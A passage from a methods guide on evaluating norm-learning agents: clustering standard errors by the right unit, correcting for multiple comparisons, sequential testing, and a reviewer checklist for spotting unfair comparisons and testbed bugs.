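The right unit of analysis depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the sampling or treatment assignment should determine this choice. If the hidden norms are a sample from a larger population and the claim is about that population, the analyst should average each learner's results on each norm and count each average as one observation.

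*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) follows this approach with tasks instead of norms. For each benchmark, it averages three random seeds on each of 40 tasks and compares the 40 pairs of averages. Averaging over tasks and then pairing by seed would hide the differences between tasks and make the intervals misleadingly narrow. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies how training runs differ, so it uses the training seed as its unit and does not count each of the 200 test questions as a separate observation.

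A researcher can also limit the claim to the norms in the testbed. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) keeps its tasks fixed and resamples only the seeds within each task, so its intervals are valid for those tasks but don't account for uncertainty about new ones.

Grouping observations by the wrong unit when calculating standard errors can produce many false findings. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) examines experiments that compare matched pairs, such as two similar villages. Grouping by village instead of by pair can raise the false positive rate from 5% to 16.5%. In one set of published regressions, the number of significant effects fell from 162 to 109 after regrouping by pair. In a norm testbed, the two learners' results on the same norm form the pair.

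### Planned comparisons and early stopping

Three learners make three pairs, so testing every pair in every condition means 324 tests. With an error rate of 5%, about 16 would be significant even if the learners were equally good. The designer should choose a few comparisons before seeing the results, such as the three pairs under each demonstrator type, and correct for their number. For three tests, the Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

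A statistically insignificant result does not show that two learners are equally good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wide interval may only mean that the experiment was too small. If the interval for the difference runs from −8 to +12 points, either learner could be clearly better.

Designers may want to add norms when a result is close, but repeating an ordinary test after each addition increases the risk of a false positive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a sequential test that allows repeated checks of the data and needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which distinguished between robot policies faster than success or failure alone. Balanced accuracy on held-out steps could serve as the graded score for norm learners.

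### What a reviewer can check

| Sign of an unfair comparison | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Every label appears in the hidden norm | Results with irrelevant labels added |
| The hidden norms all come from one learner's own language | Norms written by someone who did not build any of the learners |
| The demonstrators choose routes exactly as one learner assumes | Results with another choice rule |
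| Rivals use default settings from another task | The number of settings tried for each learner, and the practice norms |
| Only one learner receives the task reward or sanctions | Results with and without that input |
| The paper gives no norm-blind score | The share of test episodes that an agent passes without learning anything |
| The error bars treat episodes as independent | The number of different norms, and intervals based on them |
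| The paper leaves out failed runs or reports only the best seeds | Results for every run, with crashes listed |

Reporting only the best seeds can change the results substantially. Patterson and colleagues came closest to the published SAC results when they kept the best five of 30 seeds for each algorithm, a practice they reject.

The choice of test environments can also change which method wins. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets from their 57 robot and navigation datasets and found that three different algorithms each came first on some subset of 10 to 12. The winner on a random subset differed from the winner on the full set about 25% of the time with subsets of 10, and about 15% of the time with subsets of 20. A reviewer of a norm study should ask when the designer chose the norms and whether removing one class of norms changes the winner. In NormGym, Opus's lead over Sol would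 disappear without the queue norms.

A reviewer with access to the recordings should also look for bugs in the testbed. *Faster and Better?* (2026) describes a procedure for investigating surprising improvements on robot benchmarks. The investigator confirms that both runs used the same task instance and settings, then watches pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed, to see whether the automatic checker judged them correctly. For a norm testbed, the most useful runs to watch are those where a learner beats the oracle or the norm-blind agent passes, because either result may mean that the checker does not enforce the hidden norm.
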